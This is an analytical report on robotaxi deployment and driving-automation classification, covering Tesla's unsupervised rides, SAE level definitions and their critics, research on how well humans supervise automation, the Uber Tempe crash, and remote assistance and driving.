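In April 2026 Tesla launched rides without monitors in Dallas and Houston. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), a report for investors, listed Austin, Dallas and Houston as "Ramping Unsupervised" and the Bay Area as "Safety Driver", but gave no number of cars for any of them. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the first Houston zone covered about 25 square miles, well away from downtown. Tesla dropped the monitor in Miami in July.

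By mid-August, nearly 14 months after the launch, the monitors were apparently gone from Austin too. Tesla put the Cybercab into service there on 3 September (Condon, 2026, *'A Storm of Cybercabs'*). The Cybercab reached Dallas in November.

On 19 November, Kothari listed Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Kothari mentioned supervising drivers only for the Bay Area. The list did not include Phoenix or Las Vegas, where Tesla had reported preparations in April.

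### What Tesla announces and what observers count

Tesla states its public milestones mostly in miles. It claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles in July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*) and more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). A customer in Austin can't tell from either total how likely she is to get a car without a monitor.

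The evidence for the August change came from Robotaxi Tracker, a crowdsourced project run by Ethan McKanna. Over two weeks it logged 170 Tesla rides in 54 cars in Austin, and none had a monitor on board. McKanna told The Verge that cars he had marked as supervised were now giving unsupervised rides. Passengers gave similar accounts on Reddit and X.

The 170 rides were not a random sample. Most of the data comes from people who let an app log their rides automatically, and they may ride at different times or in different parts of the city from other customers. If the sample had been random, the true share of rides with a monitor would very probably have been below 2 per cent. McKanna had also spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team, which is a reason for some caution, although his figures earlier that summer had suggested that the company's unsupervised fleet was stalling or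 even shrinking.

The fleet counts are less certain than the finding about monitors. A week before the August report, the tracker showed only 28 active unsupervised cars across six markets. McKanna then revised his sources, because some figures had been lagging, and found 54 in Austin alone. An unknown part of that increase was cars he had missed before, so it doesn't represent a week's growth. The Next Web also repeated a report that the Austin fleet had shrunk to around 17, which is hard to reconcile with 54 cars giving rides there in a fortnight.

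Elsewhere, the tracker data suggest that Tesla runs few driverless cars over a large area. McKanna counted roughly 30 in Dallas and Houston combined in August. When Tesla extended its Houston zone to downtown on 26 October, Lambert found 34 driverless Model Ys on the tracker for the whole city.

These counts also rely on riders, who can report that the front seats were empty but can't tell whether someone was watching from an office. The best-supported conclusion is that Tesla had removed its on-board monitors in Austin by August 2026. Only Tesla can document whether anyone was still supervising those cars.

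### Waymo, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Waymo opened rides without a safety driver to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, more than five years before Tesla's first such rides. By August 2026 it had over 300 driverless cars in Austin and about 4,000 in other cities, according to Engadget. Its other markets include the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Atlanta and Miami. In Austin, Waymo had more than five times as many driverless cars as the tracker had found for Tesla.

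Amazon's Zoox opened its service to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and began carrying public riders in San Francisco that November. Its vehicle has no steering wheel or driver's seat, and passengers sit facing each other. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, noted that Waymo and Zoox, but not Tesla, can offer paid driverless rides in California.

Not every American robotaxi company had moved to driverless operation by 2026. In March of that year, Markey's office described Motional as typically operating with a human supervisor in the car.

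China allowed companies to remove staff from robotaxis in stages. In April 2022 Beijing let Baidu and Pony.ai carry passengers with the driver's seat empty, as long as a safety employee sat in the front passenger seat. That August Baidu received permission to charge for rides with no employee on board in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. In March 2023 Baidu and Pony.ai both received permits for cars with no employee on board in a district of Beijing. A third Chinese company, WeRide, began commercial driverless rides in Abu Dhabi in November 2025. Baidu reported more than 1,000 driverless vehicles in mid-2025. Pony.ai's robotaxi fleet passed 1,000 by the end of that year, though some of its cars may not have been driverless.

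The supervision test is harder to apply to the Chinese services than to Waymo. Guidelines that China's transport ministry issued in December 2023 let a company replace the safety employee in a fully automated taxi with a remote one, but require at least one remote employee for every three cars. One person could plausibly watch three cars at once, but one Waymo agent could not watch 43. A taxi with nobody in the front is still supervised if the remote employee's job is to watch its feeds and step in when it errs, but it is driverless if the employee only responds to requests for advice from the car.

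## Why a level states the maker's intent, and what critics propose instead

A maker assigns an SAE level according to what it intends the finished product to require of its user. A system being tested can therefore be correctly called Level 4 even if its rides are supervised, meaning that an employee has to watch the whole drive.

### The design-intent rule

Makers assign levels to their own features. According to SAE International, no complete set of tests could conclusively identify or verify a feature's level. For example, an inspector might ride in a car for a month without seeing it make a mistake. She would know that the system drives well, but not whether the maker is counting on someone to catch any mistakes it makes later. To find that out, she would need the owner's manual or the design documents.

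Poor driving does not automatically change a feature's level either. The level also does not show whether the feature is safe. A critic may argue that a supposed Level 4 feature is really Level 3, but cannot use J3016 to call it "non-compliant" or "unsafe".

Each feature has exactly one level, and it is always a whole number. SAE International rules out levels such as 2.5 and 4.7 because they would blur the division of roles.

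The treatment of prototypes follows from four premises:

1. A level describes the roles that a feature's design gives to the human and the system.
2. The design that counts is the one the maker intends for production.
3. This applies to test vehicles as well as to vehicles already on sale.
4. A test driver supervises a prototype because of the testing, and the production design has no such role.

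A prototype that its maker intends to turn into a Level 4 taxi is therefore Level 4 from its first day on the road, even if the test driver has to take over every mile, while a consumer feature that its maker designs for permanent supervision is Level 2 even if the owner has not had to intervene for months. Both cars could make the same left turn with a person watching, and the prototype might drive worse overall despite its higher level.

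SAE International made the rule so that users can learn from the level what their role will be when the feature is engaged. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, describes a level and an ODD together as a developer's promise to the public. That promise is more useful to someone thinking of buying the finished car than to a cyclist riding beside the prototype, who would rather know how well it drives now and whether anyone is ready to brake.

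The rule also has a practical advantage. If supervision turned every prototype into a Level 2 car, the laws on testing Level 4 systems with a driver on board would apply to no one. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith made a similar argument in 2016, when Uber was testing its self-driving cars in California without following the state's testing rules. Smith (2021) wrote in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* that testing an autonomous vehicle with a driver may be an oxymoron, but the legislature must have meant the phrase to cover something.

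### What Tesla told California

One objection is that a company can declare whatever intention suits its regulator. The US government's 2016 policy limited this freedom. Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reports that makers were to determine their level "in conformity with" SAE's definitions, and that NHTSA would tell them if it disagreed. But a regulator who doubts a label has to work out what the company intends, and most of the evidence is the company's own statements.

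California regulates lower-level systems more lightly. Its permit and reporting requirements for autonomous vehicles do not apply to driver assistance that needs a human to control or monitor the car.

In late 2020, Tesla was testing City Streets, the part of its Full Self-Driving feature that drives on ordinary roads, with a small group of employees and customers. That November, it told California's DMV that the software could not recognise or respond to such things as road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones, as Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reported. In a December letter quoted by The Deep Dive, Tesla wrote that the final release would still be Level 2 because it expected no changes "that would shift the responsibility for the entire DDT to the system".

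Musk, however, was telling the public that Tesla would reach Level 5 by the end of 2021. California DMV officials asked about this forecast in a call with Tesla on 9 March 2021, when the pilot had 824 cars, all but 71 of them with employees. According to the DMV's notes of the call (California DMV, 2021), CJ Moore, answering for Tesla's engineers, said the forecast did not match "engineering reality" and that Tesla was at Level 2. He said the system would have to drive something like one or two million miles per driver intervention to reach higher levels.

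J3016 assigns a level according to the maker's intent, whereas Moore treats it as a score that a system earns by driving well. Under J3016, if Tesla was developing City Streets into a product that needed no supervision, the system's poor record so far would not have made it Level 2. Moore's threshold may still be a sensible way to decide when people can stop watching.

### The critique by Widen and Koopman

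William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, made this case against Tesla in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021). They compared Tesla's public description of FSD with the definition of Level 4, phrase by phrase. Tesla said it had designed the system for short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". That covers the whole driving task and the fallback, with no expectation that a user will intervene. Tesla's phrase "almost all circumstances" implies a limited domain, and so Level 4 rather than Level 5. If Tesla did expect owners to perform the fallback, the feature would be Level 3, which California also regulated as autonomous.

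Widen and Koopman thought the people using the software were effectively test drivers, because Tesla called them beta testers and chose who could take part. The DMV's notes support this view. Tesla tracked when the feature failed or a driver turned it off, used video of these events to improve the feature, and called the events "disengagements", the usual term in tests of autonomous cars.

Their close reading of Tesla's letters is less convincing. They found no unambiguous statement that the beta was Level 2. But Tesla wrote in its December letter that the final release would "continue to be" Level 2, which implies that the feature already was, and the DMV's notes record Tesla saying so outright.

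The stronger point is that Tesla described its intentions differently to the regulator and to customers. Earlier that month, Koopman (2021), in *Is Tesla Full Self Driving Level 2, or Level 4?*, had argued that a company is either deploying a feature as Level 2 or testing it as Level 4, not both. If Tesla meant FSD to stay supervised, it was giving buyers the wrong idea. Otherwise, it should have told the regulator that the feature was Level 4.

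Because levels belong to features, Tesla could answer that City Streets was a Level 2 product and that any future unsupervised version would be a different feature. An outsider would find this claim hard to refute, because the two might share most of their software and differ mainly in what Tesla intended people to do.

Smith proposed describing such a system with two levels. The *functional* level is what the developer assumes the system can do now, and the *aspirational* level is what the developer hopes it will eventually do. By this account, FSD was functionally a driver support feature and aspirationally an automated driving system. J3016 allows only one level per feature, but the two together are more informative than either alone.

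Smith agreed that California should apply its testing rules to Tesla. But he saw a problem with relying on J3016, because the DMV's regulations at the time cited an older edition without the sentence about test drivers that Widen and Koopman quoted. He based his own argument on state law, writing that FSD had the capability to drive without a human monitoring it but not yet to do so safely, much as some children can drive a car.

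The dispute matters for safety because the level affects who sits at the wheel. Koopman regards SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), known as J3018, as the minimum for a skilled safety driver in a Level 4 test. But J3018 doesn't cover tests of Level 1 and 2 features, so a company that calls its prototype Level 2 can give it to ordinary car owners without departing from the guidance. Koopman calls this the "Level 2 loophole" in Safe Autonomy's *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021).

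### Level 2 in San Francisco, autonomous in Austin

The argument resumed when Tesla began to run taxis. In July 2025 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, said that Tesla could not carry the public in an autonomous vehicle in the Bay Area, even with a safety driver. Tesla could carry passengers only in a "non-autonomous vehicle" with a human driver, according to The Star's *Tesla to roll out human-driven chauffeur service in Bay Area* (2025).

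Tesla (2026) told the commission in February that its Bay Area taxis used FSD (Supervised), a Level 2 system, and were not autonomous vehicles under California law. In a footnote to the same filing, Tesla wrote that it had operated "an autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025. The first Austin taxis carried monitors, so Tesla was using both classifications for rides that an employee supervised.

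The two labels may still be consistent under J3016, because the software may have differed between the cities and Tesla intended to remove the Austin monitors. The filing mentions in-car drivers only for California, though Electrek (2026) took it as an admission that Tesla relied on them in Austin as well.

The classification determines what the public can find out. A commission official confirmed in March 2026 that Tesla is exempt from the reports that Waymo and Zoox must file, according to EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026). Those reports cover trip locations, miles travelled, and any time a car is stuck for more than two minutes or needs remote intervention. Waymo had asked the commission to require quarterly reports from Level 2 ride services too. Tesla (2025) replied that this would "conflate distinct technologies" and produce a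 large amount of data of little value.

To tell which kind of taxi works better in San Francisco, people would need the same figures for both, though Tesla is right that a car with a responsible driver differs from one without. The commission included driver assistance in the scope of the rulemaking it opened in August 2025. A year later, CPUC's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026) addressed issues including airports and changes to a car's ODD, but not Level 2 ride services.

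### Other ways to classify the same car

The table shows how J3016 and three alternatives would classify one model of car, with a steering wheel, in four situations. In the first, a trained employee supervises a prototype on city streets, and the maker intends it to become a driverless taxi. In the second, an owner supervises a version on the same streets, and the maker intends it to stay supervised. In the third, an owner reads a book while the car drives on the motorway, and the car can always pull over by itself. In the fourth, the finished taxi carries a passenger with nobody in the front and nobody watching.

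| Scheme | Employee supervises the prototype | Owner supervises in the city | Owner reads on the motorway | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J3016 | Level 4 | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| Koopman's modes | Road Testing | Probably Road Testing, because the car turns at junctions | Automated | Autonomous |
| Mobileye's categories | Eyes-on | Eyes-on | Eyes-off, hands-off | No driver |
| British law | A human driver | A human driver | User in charge | No user in charge |

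Koopman (2021), in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, sorts cars by who is responsible for safety at a given moment. In *Assistive* mode, a person drives with some help. In *Supervised* mode, the car drives, and an ordinary driver watches and takes over when necessary. In *Automated* mode, the driver can ignore the road but remains responsible for tasks such as buckling in children and dealing with the aftermath of a crash. In *Autonomous* mode, the car must also handle those tasks or call for help. *Road Testing* is a separate mode in which a trained safety driver makes up for the faults of an immature system and the testing organisation is responsible for safety.

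Koopman's modes distinguish a prototype from a finished taxi, even though both are Level 4 under J3016. They also make it easier to see who is to blame after a crash. He proposes using them with the public and legislators, and would leave the SAE levels to engineers.

Koopman's modes are less precise than J3016 about the fallback. Koopman puts Level 3 under Supervised because the driver may have to act without notice, but J3016 expects her to do so only for failures she can feel, such as a burst tyre. Somebody must also decide when a system is too immature for ordinary owners. Koopman draws the line at turns at junctions. This rule is easy to apply, but a maker with a very good city system would surely contest it.

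A law could use the same distinction without adopting all five modes. In *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation & Trust*, Widen and Koopman (2022) proposed that regulators separate test platforms from production vehicles and apply J3018 to every test platform, whatever level its maker claims. That would close the Level 2 loophole only if regulators could recognise a test platform even when its maker calls it a production vehicle.

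Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, bases its categories on what the person at the wheel has to do. *Defining a New Taxonomy for Consumer Autonomous Vehicles* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2023) lists four: eyes-on/hands-on, eyes-on/hands-off, eyes-off/hands-off and no driver. A car buyer can understand these at once. They also separate features that require hands on the wheel from those that don't, even when SAE classifies both as Level 2.

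The eyes-off category merges Levels 3 and 4 and sets a stricter condition than Level 3. If the driver does not take over when the car reaches the end of its operating domain, the car must be able to stop on the shoulder, because Mobileye's executives consider a stop in the lane unsafe. A qualified driver must still be in the seat so that, once the car has stopped, they can deal with situations such as a police officer directing traffic.

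Mobileye's scheme would give the prototype and the owner's car the same label if both drivers had the same instructions about keeping their hands on the wheel. The label would no longer depend on the maker's intentions, but it would not show that one of the cars is an experiment. The scheme also suits Mobileye's business, since the company already sells an eyes-on/hands-off system and presents it as the base for its eyes-off products. The scheme has no obvious category for a robotaxi with a safety monitor in the passenger seat.

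Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses on legal responsibility. A *user in charge* is a person in a position to control the car while an authorised self-driving feature drives it. They are not liable for the way the car drives, but must take over if it gives them proper notice. A journey with *no user in charge* has no such person, and a licensed operator has duties towards the car instead. These categories make legal responsibility clear but provide little information about what the technology can do. Level 3 and Level 4 features can both have a user in charge, and all driver assistance falls outside the scheme, from cruise control to a car that steers itself across a city.

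Under the Act, the maker's intention matters but is not enough. To be authorised as self-driving, a car must be designed to travel autonomously and be able to do so safely and legally, and the government decides whether it can. A car does not count as travelling autonomously while someone is monitoring it so that they can intervene immediately. By that test, neither Tesla's Bay Area taxis nor its first taxis in Austin were travelling autonomously, whatever Tesla planned for them later.

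## How well people supervise automated driving

People tend to supervise a machine less well as it becomes more reliable. A safety driver has to watch for a mistake that may not come all day, recognise it without warning and act within a second or two. As the software improves, the driver gets less practice at catching mistakes and has more reason to trust the car.

### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

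Psychologists knew about this problem long before robotaxis existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about people who oversee industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

Bainbridge, drawing on vigilance experiments from 1950, wrote that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively watch something that hardly changes. She concluded that monitoring required an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

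The half-hour limit may not apply exactly to driving, because there is more to look at on a street than on a control panel, but there is some evidence of a similar decline. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-minute experiment in which people pressed a button whenever they noticed a hazard. Overall, they did about as well with Level 2 automation as when driving themselves, but their performance fell more steeply over the drive with the automation on.

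A supervisor also loses track of what is going on. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive up to half an hour before taking over the controls, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A safety driver who has to take over suddenly has no such time, and may not know that a motorcycle has come up beside her. This can happen even when she isn't using a phone because, as *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out, drivers' minds tend to wander when the task is monotonous.

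People also get worse at manual control when they don't practise it. An operator who was once an expert may be out of practice when something unusual happens and the job requires more skill than normal.

Trust makes supervision worse, since each uneventful mile gives people a reason to check less carefully. Trust also depends on how dangerous the road seems. In an experiment reported in *How Can I Trust You?*, people rated their trust in the automation at an average of 5.72 in a low-risk drive and 3.77 in a high-risk one. Supervisors may therefore be least careful on quiet streets, even though a child can still run out.

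Bainbridge was sceptical of simple remedies. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators seldom have to intervene.

### Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel

Carmakers commonly use instructions, attention warnings and a rule about keeping hands on the wheel to try to keep drivers engaged. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested all three on a track in Sweden with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked as test drivers or on automated driving.

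Each participant supervised a Volvo that drove almost perfectly for 30 minutes, following another car at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved around an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, revealing it about three seconds before the Volvo would reach it.

The first 30 drivers received only brief instructions to supervise and no reminders. Eleven of them took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and the longest glance away lasted 39.6 seconds. One driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself in this round, and only one person started steering before it braked.

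For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake. They had fuller instructions and got a warning if they looked away too long. The warnings made them watch the road much more, but 21 of them (28 per cent) still hit the obstacle.

Sixty of those 76 had also been told in training that the car would not detect objects in the road, yet 16 of the 60 crashed. Half of the 60 had to keep their hands on the wheel, and nine of these 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who could take their hands off. The difference is too small to suggest that the hands-on rule did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

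Most of those who crashed had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. "At first I trusted the car," said one driver, who tried to brake too late. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reanalysed the same 76 drives and found that all the drivers who crashed reported high trust. Some hit the obstacle without putting their hands on the wheel. The drivers rated their trust after the event, so the ratings may not match what they believed beforehand, although a crash is more likely to lower trust than raise it.

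Victor and colleagues describe the 21 drivers who crashed as having their eyes on the obstacle, which is slightly overstated. Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, about six glanced away at some point in the last five seconds. Looking away still mattered, but it doesn't fully explain the crashes.

The 28 per cent figure is also a poor estimate for public roads. The participants knew they were in an experiment, with staff in the back seat and a soft target ahead, and two of the five who hit the bag in the second round said they had deliberately not intervened. The experiment does establish that a driver may fail to act even when a camera confirms that she is watching the road.

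Drivers can be slow to react even when they have no reason to expect the automation to help. Lee and colleagues told 48 people in a simulator that the automation could not respond to any hazard. When driving manually, most acted before a potential hazard, such as a pedestrian walking towards the kerb, became a real one, but with hands-off Level 2 automation they tended to react only afterwards. Lee and colleagues also cite a study in which people responded faster to failures that came without warning when their hands were on the wheel, so the Volvo result does not settle whether requiring hands on the wheel is useful.

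Field studies on public roads have also found lapses in attention among drivers supervising automation. In a study published in 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 20 drivers for a month. Those who had a Volvo with lane centring were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot engaged and set off 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles.

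*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes a Tesla user who several times forgot to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or taking a phone call, until the car beeped and the system switched off.

### How long a takeover takes

*Takeover time* is the interval between an alert or visible hazard and the driver's first steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, almost all in simulators. The results averaged 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). At 45 mph, a car travels about 55 metres in that time, before the brakes take effect.

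Results for takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the tasks differed. The slowest came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown, so they had no need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when a sound or vibration alerted them and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment. Drivers were slower if they had been holding a device or looking at something else. Age had no consistent effect.

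Traffic also affects how quickly drivers take over from the automation. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues summarise, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

Average takeover times are a poor basis for safety decisions because a few people take far longer than the rest. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that collisions come from these outliers. They also point out that takeover time does not measure takeover quality, since a driver can take the wheel quickly and still steer into another car.

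These figures apply most directly to Level 3, where the system issues requests to intervene. Most of these experiments start timing only after the driver has been alerted to a problem, whereas a robotaxi's safety driver usually has to notice it unprompted.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

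| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system did | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2 | 45 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and assumed she was stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" several times | Looking down |
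| 2.6 | 45 | Classified her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 | Recognised that a collision was imminent and held off braking for one second | Looked up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | 41 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
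| 0.02 | 39 | Disengaged when the driver took the wheel | Began to steer left |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But Uber's software discarded an object's past movements whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept treating her as newly detected and never identified that she was crossing the road. Uber also had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

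Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software paused to check the hazard or let the operator take over, but it did not alert her when the pause began. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash, the system would not brake that hard just to make the impact less severe.

That design made the safety driver the main protection in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap of the same route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

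An attentive driver would probably have had time to stop. Herzberg was in the normal field of view when the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that braking hard within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car short of her. A driver with a foot over the brake, as Uber required, could have reacted that quickly, but one who took 2.72 seconds, the simulator average, would have braked too late.

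The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also found that Uber had removed or neglected several other safeguards:

- Uber switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with those features on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.
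- About five months before the crash, Uber went from two employees per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining employee also had to record unusual events on a tablet. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, used two.
- Supervisors rarely looked at the video from the inward-facing cameras. Even so, over the ten months to February 2018 they caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rules. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine.
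- The testing division had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

The NTSB called the driver's distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, meaning that people monitor a system too little because it rarely fails. Streaming a show was also misconduct, but the company had already caught 18 people using phones and could have predicted that someone else would. Its only remaining protection depended on drivers staying off their phones.

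### How a supervisor masks the software's errors

Suppose that once every 10,000 miles, a robotaxi's software makes an error that will cause a crash unless someone steps in. That is 100 errors per million miles. A safety driver who catches 99 per cent of them misses one, so the company records one crash per million miles. If the company then removes the driver and changes nothing else, it can expect 100 crashes per million miles.

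The general rule is:

crashes per million miles = crash-bound errors per million miles × (1 − catch rate)

The crash rate depends heavily on the share of errors the safety driver catches. With the same software, a driver who catches 99.9 per cent of errors would have 0.1 crashes per million miles, and one who catches 90 per cent would have 10. A driver who catches 72 per cent, the share of the Volvo drivers who avoided the obstacle, would have 28. A company could therefore cut its crash rate nearly a hundredfold by hiring better safety drivers, without changing the software.

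The rule also works in reverse. Every car in the next table has the same supervised record of one crash per million miles, but the software differs greatly from car to car.

| Catch rate | Crash-bound errors per million miles | Crashes per million miles with the safety driver | Crashes per million miles without her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 10 |
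| 50% | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The supervised crash rate alone isn't enough to tell these four cars apart, because it measures the software and the human together. A company that wants to remove the human needs to know how the software performs on its own.

Better software can leave the crash rate unchanged. Suppose the company reduces its software's errors from 100 to ten per million miles, and the safety driver, who now sees so few, becomes less attentive and catches only 90 per cent of them instead of 99. There is still one crash per million miles. If she caught only 80 per cent, there would be two, even though the software made a tenth as many errors.

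The problem is even harder to see in a small test fleet. In 100,000 miles, the software in the original example makes about ten errors that would cause a crash without a safety driver. If the safety driver catches 99 per cent of such errors, there is roughly a 90 per cent chance that the company sees no crash at all.

The calculation treats every error as equally easy to catch, but a person has more time to react when a car drifts slowly out of its lane than when it swerves. Safety drivers can also cause crashes. In one incident before Tempe, an Uber employee took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. A cautious driver will also take over in situations that the software would have handled, so counting takeovers doesn't show how many errors would have led to a crash. These complications change the numbers, but they don't make it any easier to tell from the crash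 record alone how well the software drives.

### Do trained safety drivers do better?

Most of these experiments tested ordinary drivers, so the results may not apply to the staff who supervise robotaxis. Those staff are paid to watch the road, know that the system is unfinished and may be monitored by a camera.

Some evidence supports the company's position. Liang and colleagues describe 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, with an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the mostly simulator-based studies. Both the drivers and the situations differed, so training may not be the reason. Practice does seem to help, since people in the takeover experiments were quicker if they had already experienced a takeover.

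Uber's earlier record was also not obviously bad. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the Uber in 33 of them, and the Uber hit something in only two. Its safety drivers may well have been catching most of the software's mistakes, but nobody can calculate the share they caught without knowing how many mistakes there were.

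Uber's driver in Tempe was a trained professional. The company's course lasted at least three weeks and included dummy pedestrians that moved into the road on a closed track. She had completed the test route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Her training did not keep her watching the road once she was alone in the car and nobody checked the video.

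Monitoring is the more promising part of the company's case. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed cameras that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also limited drivers to four hours behind the wheel per shift. The NTSB considered these changes a start. They should prevent another case like Tempe, where the driver wasn't looking, but they would be less help to drivers like the Volvo drivers who saw the obstacle and waited for the car to act.

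None of these studies measured what share of dangerous errors professional safety drivers catch. A company could measure this by planting failures on a closed track without telling its drivers when to expect them. Bainbridge advised against using artificial failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the machine, but some distrust would be useful in a safety driver.

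The advantage of professionals may also shrink as testing goes on. A driver in an early prototype has to intervene often, which keeps her in practice and gives her little reason to trust the car. After months in a nearly finished robotaxi, when the company is deciding whether it still needs her, her situation is closer to that of the Volvo employees after half an hour of faultless driving.

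## Remote assistance and remote driving

A remote assistant helps when the car contacts her, and she deals with one short task at a time. She does not have to watch for the car's mistakes, a task that wears down safety drivers, but she can help only with problems the car has detected. A remote driver, by contrast, steers, brakes and accelerates the car from a distance.

### Advice and control

SAE International defines *remote assistance* as information or advice that a distant person gives a driverless vehicle to help it continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. In *remote driving*, a distant person performs some or all of the dynamic driving task (DDT) or the fallback in real time, including steering, braking, accelerating and changing gear. J3016 does not count this as driving automation, since a human is driving.

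In one of the standard's examples of remote assistance, a Level 4 car comes to unannounced roadworks and reports that it can't get round them. A remote assistant gives it a new path, which it follows to finish its trip. In another example, the assistant looks through the car's cameras and identifies an object in the lane as an empty bag.

In one example of remote driving, a delivery vehicle on a closed campus has a system failure and parks itself at the roadside. A remote driver then drives it back to its yard by wireless control.

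A remote assistant can draw a path for the car, but SAE International gives only a remote driver the authority to overrule the automated driving system (ADS) on steering and speed. The remote driver must also watch for hazards. If an assistant draws a path that crosses the oncoming lane, the ADS must still detect an approaching van and wait for it.

Companies and journalists often call remote driving "teleoperation". The standard avoids the word because people use it inconsistently.

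Some companies have made remote driving impossible by design. One is Aurora, which runs driverless trucks and was among the seven companies that answered Senator Markey's inquiry. Interiano (2026) told him in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that neither Aurora's staff nor an outsider could remotely control a truck's steering, brakes or accelerator.

Waymo has a tool that is harder to classify. If a car has stopped on a fast road in the lane beside the shoulder, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. In February 2026 Waymo said that nobody had used the tool outside training. The prompt is advice if the car checks for hazards itself and can override the prompt, but it is remote driving if the car relies on the employee to spot a person walking in front of it.

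### Why remote fallback means Level 3

SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 car with nobody in it that reaches a crash scene where emergency workers are redirecting traffic and issues a request to intervene. A *remote fallback-ready user* then takes over and drives the car remotely. The feature is Level 3 because it is designed to rely on this user taking over. A Level 4 car at the same scene might request advice, but it must be able to reach a minimal risk condition if nobody responds.

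The remote user must also be receptive to obvious failures that the system has not reported, such as a burst tyre. That is hard from an office, where she can't feel the car pull to one side and would need some equivalent signal.

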